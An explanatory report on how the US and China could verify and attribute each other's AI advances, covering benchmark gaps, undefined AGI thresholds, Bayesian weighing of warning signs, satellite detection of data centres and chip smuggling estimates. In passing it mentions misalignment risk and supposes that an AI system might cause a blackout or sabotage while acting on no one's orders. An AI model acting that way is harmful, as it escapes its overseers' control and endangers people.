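# Verifying and attributing AI advances when rival states reach them at the same time

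## What it means for rivals to reach advanced AI together

The United States and China lead the development of artificial intelligence (AI), and they may reach a new, strategically important level of it within weeks or months of each other. Each government would then have to judge, on poor evidence, what the other has, where it came from and whether any promise about its use will hold. Most of this work is what arms control calls verification and attribution. Verification is any process that gives one state justified confidence that another is keeping to an agreed rule. Attribution means establishing who is responsible for an act, or where a capability came from. States have decades of practice at both with missiles and chemical plants, but AI is harder, largely because of how developers build it.

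### How a frontier model is made, and what outsiders can see

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, instead of hand-written rules. Developers set the weights by training. In the first and most expensive stage, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process an enormous collection of text, images and other data for weeks or months, while an algorithm adjusts the weights after each mistake. A second stage refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers to problems in mathematics or programming. Running the finished model, which is called inference, also requires chips, and lately more of them, because the newest models reason at length before they answer.

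Training an AI model takes chips, data and algorithms, and produces a file of weights. Of these, chips leave the most traces. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a narrow supply chain: TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory. Once installed, the chips need buildings, a large power supply and cooling equipment that analysts can identify on satellite images. According to the paper, satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

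Arms controllers use the term "national technical means" for a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence services, which work without the other side's cooperation. These are far better suited to monitoring data centres than code, because algorithms leave almost nothing to photograph. A better training method may be only a few pages of code, yet it lets its owner get more out of the same hardware. Weights are even harder to track, because anyone who copies the file has the model.

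That is one reason people who quantify AI so often measure compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Hardware is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each the capacity of one H100 chip. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets that capacity at 989 trillion operations per second. At that speed, 10,000 H100s would need about 117 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 100,000 would need less than 12. Real training runs take longer because they get only part of a chip's rated speed. The same draft would require international monitoring of training runs of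 10²² FLOP or more, an amount that sixteen H100s at full speed could reach in about a week.

These figures measure effort. They are only a loose guide to what the finished model can do, and ability is what worries governments.

### Thresholds that nobody has defined

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that a state treats as strategically decisive. The most discussed candidate is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people at almost all intellectual work. Another is automated AI research, since an AI that does the work of AI researchers could help develop its successors faster.

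Neither states nor experts have agreed on a definition of AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, requires less, only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller adds a capacity for autonomous self-improvement. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, prefers not to rest his argument on the term, but he expected AGI by almost any reasonable definition, at least for work done on a computer, by the end of 2027. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, put it 15 to 30 years away.

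Two governments with identical test results could therefore disagree in good faith about whether anyone had crossed the threshold. They may also be aiming for different thresholds. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that the big American companies are racing for AGI, while Chinese companies follow a state-backed strategy of fitting AI into particular industries. A country that is not aiming for a threshold could cross it without announcing it.

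Official vocabulary can also mislead. In September 2026 President Trump announced that his administration would rename AI "super intelligence", or SI, in official communications, and China's foreign ministry replied that it respected the American wording, according to The Straits Times' *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*. SI in American government texts now just means AI, while researchers use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, for an AI far more capable than people.

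### Who holds the models

When people say that a country has a capability, they usually mean that one of its companies has it. The main American companies are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. The best-known Chinese developer is DeepSeek. Nvidia and its suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands are responsible for most of the advanced chips. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers.

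For Washington, this means learning from private firms what its own side can do. Firms have reason to exaggerate, because talk of imminent AGI attracts investors, but also to keep quiet, because their methods are trade secrets. In an exercise at the research organisation RAND, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants had to weigh both an American company's claim to have reached AGI and reports about a Chinese programme. Companies also set their own timetables. Kreps (in Kreps and colleagues) warns that a corporate misstep could set off an escalation that no government chose. When a president promises restraint, the promise also depends partly on firms he does not run.

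Beijing has the same problem. As Mueller points out, Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by an American laboratory. Beijing directs its AI sector more firmly than Washington does, but the line between company and state is blurred in China too. A White House memo in April 2026 accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" copying of American models but did not accuse Beijing of endorsing it, the Los Angeles Times noted.

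### What changes when there is no clear leader

CNAS divides the competition into four phases. At first both states are pursuing AGI, then one is on the cusp of it, then only one has it, and finally both do. CNAS adds that the phases may blur if AGI's arrival is neither a single event nor an observable one. The scenarios in RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) include "The New '90s", in which the United States leads and others trail, and "Cold War 2", in which development is decentralised and rivals such as China gain power. A clear leader might spend years in the third phase, with both governments aware of who is ahead. If the two states reach AGI almost together, the middle phases shrink to weeks, and a government may pass through them without knowing it.

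When rivals reach advanced AI together, the first thing they lose is spare time. A developer with a lead can spend some of it on testing and making its system safe before anyone overtakes it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sets out how much time could go to work against misalignment, the danger that an AI pursues aims its makers did not intend. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years, a determined US government one to three years, and a leading company's own head start two to nine months. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, even a company lead of one to twelve months is not expected to ensure a high degree of safety. A lead of a few weeks is at or below the bottom of both company ranges. Unless both rivals slow down, any time one spends on caution lets the other catch up or pull ahead.

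*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers evidence on whether people take more risks when they have no lead. It analyses the choices of 338 people who played a race in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe development, worth one step, or Unsafe development, worth a step and a half and a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Contrary to the researchers' advance predictions, players facing a 90% maximum were no more careful than those facing 60%, and personal attitudes to risk did not predict behaviour. In exploratory analyses, the strongest predictor was the opponent's last move, with players choosing Unsafe more often after their opponent had just done so. Players also chose Unsafe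 more often when behind and less often when ahead, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models.

Individuals gambling with their own winnings are in a very different position from governments that would share a disaster, and results that researchers did not predict need to be replicated. The results do have some theoretical support. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Armstrong and colleagues on how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe, and a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when capabilities are hidden.

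AI capabilities are often hidden. Kreps observes that AI has no counterpart to a missile count, because the progress that matters is in datasets, private code and company data centres. A company can also withhold a model for months, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Mythos, whose hacking abilities alarmed both governments. Outsiders therefore learn of advances late, and when rivals are this close, the delay can be longer than the gap between them. Suppose an American laboratory crosses a threshold in March and a Chinese one does so in April, and each government needs two months to confirm what the other has done. In late April both have the capability, but each believes that only it does. Rendall and colleagues think this could lead to war, since both sides could enter a confrontation believing they have a good chance of winning.

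Once the dates are known, the short gap between the two states needs explaining. A gap of several years would be easier to explain, because the follower would have had time to catch up by its own efforts. With a short gap, the two may have been level all along. The second may have stolen the first one's weights, or trained its model on the outputs of the first one's stronger model, a technique called distillation. It may also have had the capability for a year and hidden it, or it may still lack the capability and be bluffing. Suspicion of this kind of concealment already exists. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the Los Angeles Times that Americans wondered whether China's stated focus on applications was "a fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere."

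A tie could be safer than a victory. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes the all-out race to the expectation that whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. RAND calls the economic version, in which an early lead makes further gains easier, a "decisive economic advantage". If both states reach AGI together, neither gains that advantage, and each can use its own AI to defend against the other's. The advantage of being first may also be smaller than expected. James Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues that AGI is unlikely to make a disarming first strike on well-prepared nuclear forces reliable, so even a state far behind in AI could not safely be invaded. Kreps considers the uncertain period before AGI arrives the dangerous time, and suggests that fast progress might calm both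 sides if they can observe it. Brundage replies in effect that speed itself is the hazard, since competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety and security.

Kreps's argument depends on her explicit assumption that governments can see enough of each other's benchmarks and training runs to keep their expectations up to date. Without that visibility, a real tie may reassure no one. Mueller argues that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true, and a government that wrongly believes it is about to lose has the same motive to strike as one that is right.

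### Four questions about a rival

A government in this position has four things to find out, and they are easy to run together.

1. *Does the rival have it?* This is a question about ability. The evidence includes public test results, the rival's own claims and its stock of chips, all of which can mislead.

2. *How did it get it?* Independent research, theft and distillation can end in models that look much alike from outside. The answer matters for what comes next: a state that built its own model can probably build the next one, while a state that copied one may have to copy again.

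3. *Did it cause this event?* A power grid fails, or a data centre burns. The rival may have done it, but so may a criminal group, a faulty part or an AI system acting on no one's orders. Large missile strikes identify their sender; cyberattacks and sabotage often do not. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

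4. *Will it keep its word?* If the two agree on limits, each needs to know that the other is observing them in places it cannot freely enter. Even a complete map of the other side's chips would not show what those chips were doing.

Answering one of these questions rarely settles another. Stolen model weights work as well as weights a state trained itself, so proving that a rival stole its model does not show that the rival is weak. A state that did not cause a blackout may still be violating a treaty. But a wrong answer to one question can distort the answers to others. A government that wrongly concludes its rival stole a model will probably trust that rival less when it denies an attack or makes a promise. Because the two sides are only weeks apart in AI development, the government may have to act before it can correct the mistake.

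## Judging whether a rival has crossed a capability threshold

A government that wants to know whether its rival has a new AI capability can use the rival's claims, tests of its released models, and intelligence about its money, staff and chips. Even taken together, this evidence is weaker than what the United States had when the Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb.

The Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, in what is now Kazakhstan. Five days later, an American weather aircraft flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive particles on its filters. Fission products decay at different known rates, so laboratories could tell from the mix that a bomb had produced them and roughly when. President Truman announced the finding on 23 September. American forecasts had been much less accurate. That summer, the CIA still thought the first Soviet bomb would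 most probably come in mid-1953, almost four years after the actual test.

AI analysts can make forecasts like the CIA's from what they know of a rival's materials, people and plants, but they have no equivalent of the fallout that reveals a nuclear test. A finished training run produces a file on a storage system. The building looks the same from above, and nothing drifts across a border. A nuclear test also settles whether a state can build a bomb, whereas AI ability grows gradually towards thresholds that nobody has defined.

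### What developers claim

Most developers publish test scores with a new model, and outsiders can check some of them. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a study of the gap between American and Chinese models, compared developers' own scores with verified ones in 194 cases. The developers' figures were 5 percentage points higher on average. American and Chinese companies did not differ significantly in this, so these data give an American analyst no reason to discount Chinese scores more heavily.

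A developer can also give a misleading picture with accurate numbers. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had examined. On the benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that DeepSeek chose for its report, the model looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On a broader set that included unpublished tests, CAISI (2026) found it closer to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI got the same score as DeepSeek when it repeated one of DeepSeek's tests, so most of the disagreement seems to have come from the choice of tests.

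Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes it as standard across the industry for companies to buy training data aimed at the benchmarks on which they are behind. This is a subtler form of selection. The resulting scores are genuine, but the model's abilities may be narrower than the scores suggest.

Claims about automated AI research, one of the candidate thresholds, are harder to check because they concern work inside a company. In autumn 2026, reports from two leading American developers gave very different impressions. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its AI agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*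 (October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

Both reports could be accurate. OpenAI counted finished tasks, while Google DeepMind looked at the overall pace of progress, which may barely change if the remaining human steps are the slow ones. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, later called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). A Chinese analyst trying to decide whether American companies had automated AI research could have quoted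 Google DeepMind to support either answer within about six weeks.

### How far apart the released models are

Tests of released models are the best public evidence of a rival's capabilities, especially when a developer publishes the weights. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on rented American-designed chips and needed no help from DeepSeek. If a company offers a model only through its own online service, outsiders can test only what the company chooses to serve.

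To combine results from many benchmarks, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model *i* an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

p*ᵢⱼ* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results, assuming that a model succeeds half the time when the two are equal. It then rescales abilities so that every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are more than ten times DeepSeek V4's. To express the gap as time, CAISI finds when the trend in American scores reached DeepSeek V4's score, which put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind.

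Using its own combined index, the research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap stayed between four and 14 months.

The newest figure is smaller, at 93 days. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which is designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026 the best Chinese model in its comparison, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Anthropic model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before that date. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day afterward because no better open-weight model appeared. Any such figure therefore depends partly on when it is measured.

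On the evidence of 2026, the best public Chinese models are roughly three to eight months behind. Other measures give quite different impressions of the gap. Stanford University's AI Index declared that it had "effectively closed" because the top American model led by only 2.7% in March, Business Today (2026) reported. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 9% in May, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Yet on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which compares current models, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points in late November and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

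Two models that score within a few percentage points of each other can be several months apart in capability. CAISI recorded 97% for DeepSeek V4 and 100% for GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test, which was too easy to separate strong models. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Anyone who combines such results must decide how much weight to give each one. SPAR applied three metrics to the same data and found gaps ranging from 1.4% to 6.8%.

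Even the direction of the trend is disputed. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that CAISI's chart showed the gap widening while the Artificial Analysis index showed it roughly constant, and suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. Rankings are even less stable. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July 2026 to ninth by September because other companies had released better models. Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) reported that K3's successor ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index in October. By late November, after new American releases and a change in the index's method, models from OpenAI, Google and Meta were all ahead of it.

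All of these figures compare models that the public can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and the correction can be large. What governments want to know is the time between the two laboratories' reaching a given level:

true gap = gap between release dates + time the American model was held back − time the Chinese model was held back

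In Raschka's comparison, the two releases were 64 days apart. If Anthropic had kept its model private for 120 days and Moonshot for 30, Moonshot would have reached that level 154 days after Anthropic, or about five months. If Anthropic had waited 30 days and Moonshot 94, the two companies would have reached it on the same day. These delays are hypothetical, but delays do occur on both sides. The Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of the model's hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release two of its strongest models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

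Unreleased models may also explain an apparent change of mind by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. In June he put the American lead at six to nine months, Axios reported. Within weeks he called GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic", according to The Next Web (2026). Both statements could be true if the American lead lay in models not yet released to the public.

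The gap in months between two models doesn't show whether either has crossed a capability threshold. Two models three months apart may both be past the threshold, or both well short of it. Benchmarks rank models against each other, and no one has established which score, if any, would mean that a model could automate AI research.

### What money, staff and chips reveal

For unreleased models and secret programmes, analysts have to rely on inputs such as computing hardware. CNAS recommends that Washington build a technically sophisticated way to track these inputs, alongside performance thresholds. Satellite images and chip sales can help establish how much hardware a country has, but that leaves a lot of uncertainty about what its AI systems can do.

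DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3, from the American company xAI, came out within a month of each other in early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and 3.5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3, almost 90 times as much. On Epoch AI's capability index, R1 scored 139.3 and Grok 3 scored 138.7, a difference well within the margin of error. An analyst who knew only the two compute figures would have expected Grok 3 to be far ahead. This is an extreme case, and compute does matter, but a government trying to detect a gap of weeks needs a far more precise measure than compute.

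Staff numbers can also mislead. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, yet a few months later it produced the model that CAISI ranked as China's best. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, is mainly concerned with the opposite error, in which Americans overestimate China's abilities because of its resources. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks.

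Qian also warns against mistaking ambitions for achievements, which is a particular risk with budgets and official plans. SCSP's *AGI Memo* (2025), from an American policy organisation, identified at least two Chinese national programmes that openly aim to achieve AGI, at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. This fits poorly with the common description of Chinese strategy as focused on applications. It shows that some state-backed researchers want AGI, but not how close they are to achieving it.

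### Why a state may bluff or hide

So far the difficulties would exist even if both governments were candid. Each also has reasons not to be.

A state that is behind may gain by claiming more capability than it has. A rival that believes the claim may offer it better terms in negotiations or decide that sabotage would come too late. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that long-range missiles were coming off Soviet production lines when the Soviet Union had only a handful. Many Americans believed in a "missile gap" until satellite photographs helped to disprove it in 1961. By then the United States was enlarging its own missile force. A successful bluff may therefore backfire by prompting the rival to build up its real capability.

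A state that is ahead may prefer to keep its lead secret, even though a secret capability can't deter anyone. An announcement would invite espionage, tighter export controls or an attack on its data centres, and some capabilities are more valuable when secret. For example, an AI that finds software flaws is most useful to an attacker before the victim starts looking for those flaws.

A state that does want others to believe it has a capability can also find this difficult to prove. To demonstrate a hacking ability convincingly, it may have to reveal the flaws it could have exploited, which the rival can then repair. Unsupported claims are easy to dismiss, since a bluff may be worded much like a true announcement. Silence is equally ambiguous, since companies withhold models for ordinary commercial and safety reasons.

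### How much one warning sign should count

Suppose American analysts think there is a 10% chance that a Chinese laboratory has automated AI research. They then learn that its senior researchers have abruptly stopped publishing. They think there was an 80% chance of this happening if the laboratory had automated AI research, and a 20% chance if it had not. These estimates imply that the chance it has done so is now about 31%, although many people would conclude that it probably has.

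Imagine 1,000 such situations. In 100 of them the laboratory has crossed the threshold, and 80 of those produce the sign. In the other 900 it has not, but 180 of those produce the sign too. The analysts would therefore see it 260 times, and it would be correct in 80:

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%

The sign triples the probability that the laboratory has crossed the threshold, which is a good reason to investigate. But more than two-thirds of such alarms would still be false, because far more laboratories are below the threshold than above it.

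A second sign of the same quality would raise the probability to 64%, and a third to 88%, but only if the signs were independent. A halt to publication, a hiring freeze and new security guards could all follow from one decision to protect trade secrets, in which case the three together would be little stronger evidence than one. Deception weakens the evidence further. If hiding reduced the sign's frequency from 80% to 40% among rivals that had crossed the threshold, and bluffing raised it from 20% to 40% among those that had not, seeing the sign would leave the probability at 10%.

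The starting figure matters as much as the sign. An official who began at 50% would reach 80% after seeing the same sign. There is no record of past cases to show which starting figure is right. The 80% and 20% likelihoods are also guesses, because no one has yet watched a rival state cross such a threshold.

### How advisers reasoned in the Two Moonshots exercise

RAND has tested how people handle this kind of uncertainty by running its Two Moonshots scenario six times. In meetings led by a simulated National Security Advisor, participants had to recommend a course of action to the US President.

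In the first of the scenario's two turns, participants received American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, they learned that a leading American AI company had passed a performance threshold that it said represented AGI. The company had an interest in that claim, since it was also asking for direct government support. Predd and colleagues report that participants had to judge whether the 12-month timetable was technically plausible and whether the company was right. Participants stressed that the government needed its own capacity to understand frontier AI, at home and abroad, and a framework for working with the companies.

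Participants also debated what was holding American companies back. Many favoured more capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some discussed giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed more deeply about what it would mean if China reached AGI first. They wanted the government to be able to determine quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage, which they could not tell from the intelligence reports.

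Participants who expected the first state to reach AGI to gain a large advantage were more willing to consider measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American work or countering China's. Those who put the safety risks first were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

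Six runs of one scenario, with participants who knew it was an exercise, cannot show how a real administration would behave. RAND also did not assign beliefs at random, so a participant's general attitude to China may have produced both the belief and the advice. The sessions are still informative when used as Girven suggests in describing the wider series of exercises, with the discussions and moments of hesitation treated as data. Participants with the same briefing made opposing recommendations, and much of the difference came from assumptions they brought with them.

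Participants also disagreed about how much time they had, because they took "AGI" to mean different things. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures, including the reviews in which someone might notice that the alarm was false.

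## Finding undeclared data centres and chips

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would probably report its large data centres and open them to checks. A state that wanted to cheat could leave a data centre off the list. The other side's chance of finding it would depend mostly on the data centre's size, so the first question is how small one could be and still let a state break the agreement.

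A reasonable assumption is that real training runs get 40% of an H100's rated 989 trillion operations per second. Ten thousand H100s would then deliver:

10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

Dividing the size of a training run by this figure gives the time the run would take. Rearranging the calculation gives the number of chips that could finish it within a year.

| Size of training run | Time with 10,000 H100s | H100s needed to finish in a year |
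|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 days | 80 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | 800 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 293 days | 8,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years | 80,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in four draft agreements. One would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, one above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁷. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could exceed the strictest limit in three days but would need eight years to exceed the loosest. A government enforcing a limit of 10²⁷ has to find sites with tens of thousands of chips, while one enforcing 10²⁴ has to find sites with as few as 80, which would fit in a shipping container.

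These figures overstate how easy detection would be. A state might split one run between several smaller sites, and a site too small to train a frontier model could still run a stolen one. The compute needed for a given ability also falls over time.

### Satellite images

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a large data centre needs large cooling equipment, much of it outdoors. At 10 megawatts, the load of about 10,000 H100s, operators normally install cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that these look odd because the computers would fit into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. With 100 H100s, ordinary air-conditioning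 units are enough, and nothing visible from outside identifies the site as a data centre.

In 2025, Joshua Clymer tested whether a program that classifies satellite images could find data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The 10-megawatt limit rests on this one analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Searching a whole country also produces false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of a million ordinary buildings, analysts would have 10,000 sites to rule out.

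Satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch but good for following construction at known sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. In April 2025, for example, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed that builders had not finished laying the foundations.

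Epoch AI used the same approach in China in *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which follows a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of the land in October 2023. Analysts concluded that the first building was running in June 2025, partly because coloured streaks in the image indicated that its cooling tower fans were turning. Another building was structurally almost complete by February 2025, but they did not count it as operational until May 2026. By August 2026 they put the campus at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. The site was not hidden, since work on it began after an official ceremony, and the analysts also used company disclosures and local government announcements.

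Estimates of computing power are rough even at known sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that Epoch AI estimates power use from the type and size of the cooling units and the number of fans, and that the real cooling capacity can be twice or half the estimate. For xAI's Colossus data centre in Tennessee, the method gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

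Analysts must then guess which chips a data centre contains. Epoch AI's figures for Horinger imply that its Huawei chips use about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly twice what Koopmanschap and Barten assume for Nvidia's H100. A 10-megawatt site full of these chips would hold only about 4,800 H100-equivalents. A secret Chinese site would be easier to spot if it used Chinese chips, because it would need more power for the same computing capacity.

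### Power records and nearby sensors

AI data centres draw power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. An analyst with access to a utility's records could therefore look for large, flat loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is a manageable number. But smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which can draw up to 500 megawatts. Smaller data centres are harder to pick out, because a 1-megawatt load looks much like that of a cold store or a large hospital, and millions of customers have loads similar to a 100-kilowatt data centre's.

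Power records are still useful because a building that looks ordinary from above may use far more electricity than its apparent purpose requires. But utilities would have to share them, and a Chinese utility would be very unlikely to do so with Washington without an agreement. A site that generates its own power may not appear in the records at all.

Sensors near a building can pick up vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions from the machinery. This could help with underground sites, which cameras cannot see. But the sensors have to be placed near a suspected site, so they can confirm a suspicion but are of little use for a search. Intercepting communications is not very promising, because the enormous amounts of data that chips exchange during training stay inside the building.

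### Counting chips

Analysts can also try to trace all the chips forward from the factories, which is feasible because so few companies make them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates total sales from chip companies' revenue, then divides the chips among owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to particular companies. The unit seems to be H100-equivalents, since ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives Epoch AI's total as 20 million H100-equivalents. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI assigned 1.12 million to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to a category combining smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think analysts could also trace much of this 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a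 rough upper bound on the largest possible hidden site. At 40% utilisation, a million H100s could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month.

The margin of error in chip counts is about as large as the number of undeclared chips that would matter. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, and the correction removed around a million H100-equivalents from its "Other" category (*Changelog*, 2026). The figures for the end of 2025 were also well out of date a year later, because the computing power of new chips sold is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page.

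Ownership records also don't show where a chip is or who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of their computing power from cloud companies. A government could run a secret programme on chips openly owned by one of its large companies, and no chips would be missing from an ownership count.

The method probably helps China more than the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, and these companies have to publish accounts. Chinese companies own just over 5%, but that figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad, which are hard to count. ChinaTalk includes both and estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

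### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have supplied many anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million) reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Even the low end of that range would fill 29 sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each, although press reports describe many separate buyers, some ordering a few hundred chips at a time.

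Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The first uses indictments and press investigations of chips that left legal supply chains, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this total to account for false or overstated allegations, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000. The second uses reporters' interviews with sellers in China. It multiplies the likely number of sellers by the likely volume per seller and adds an allowance for chips that bypass them, which gives 700,000.

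Two cases account for almost 90% of the known total. In one, American prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting equipment worth $2.5 billion. In the other, Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean company Megaspeed had imported 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia could locate about 86,000. Most of the allegations remain unproven in court, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

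The largest uncertainty is the share of chip smuggling that becomes known. Epoch AI's central assumption is about 25%, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Without its other adjustments, the 282,000 in known cases would imply a total of about 350,000 if 80% of smuggling becomes known, and 2.8 million if only 10% does.

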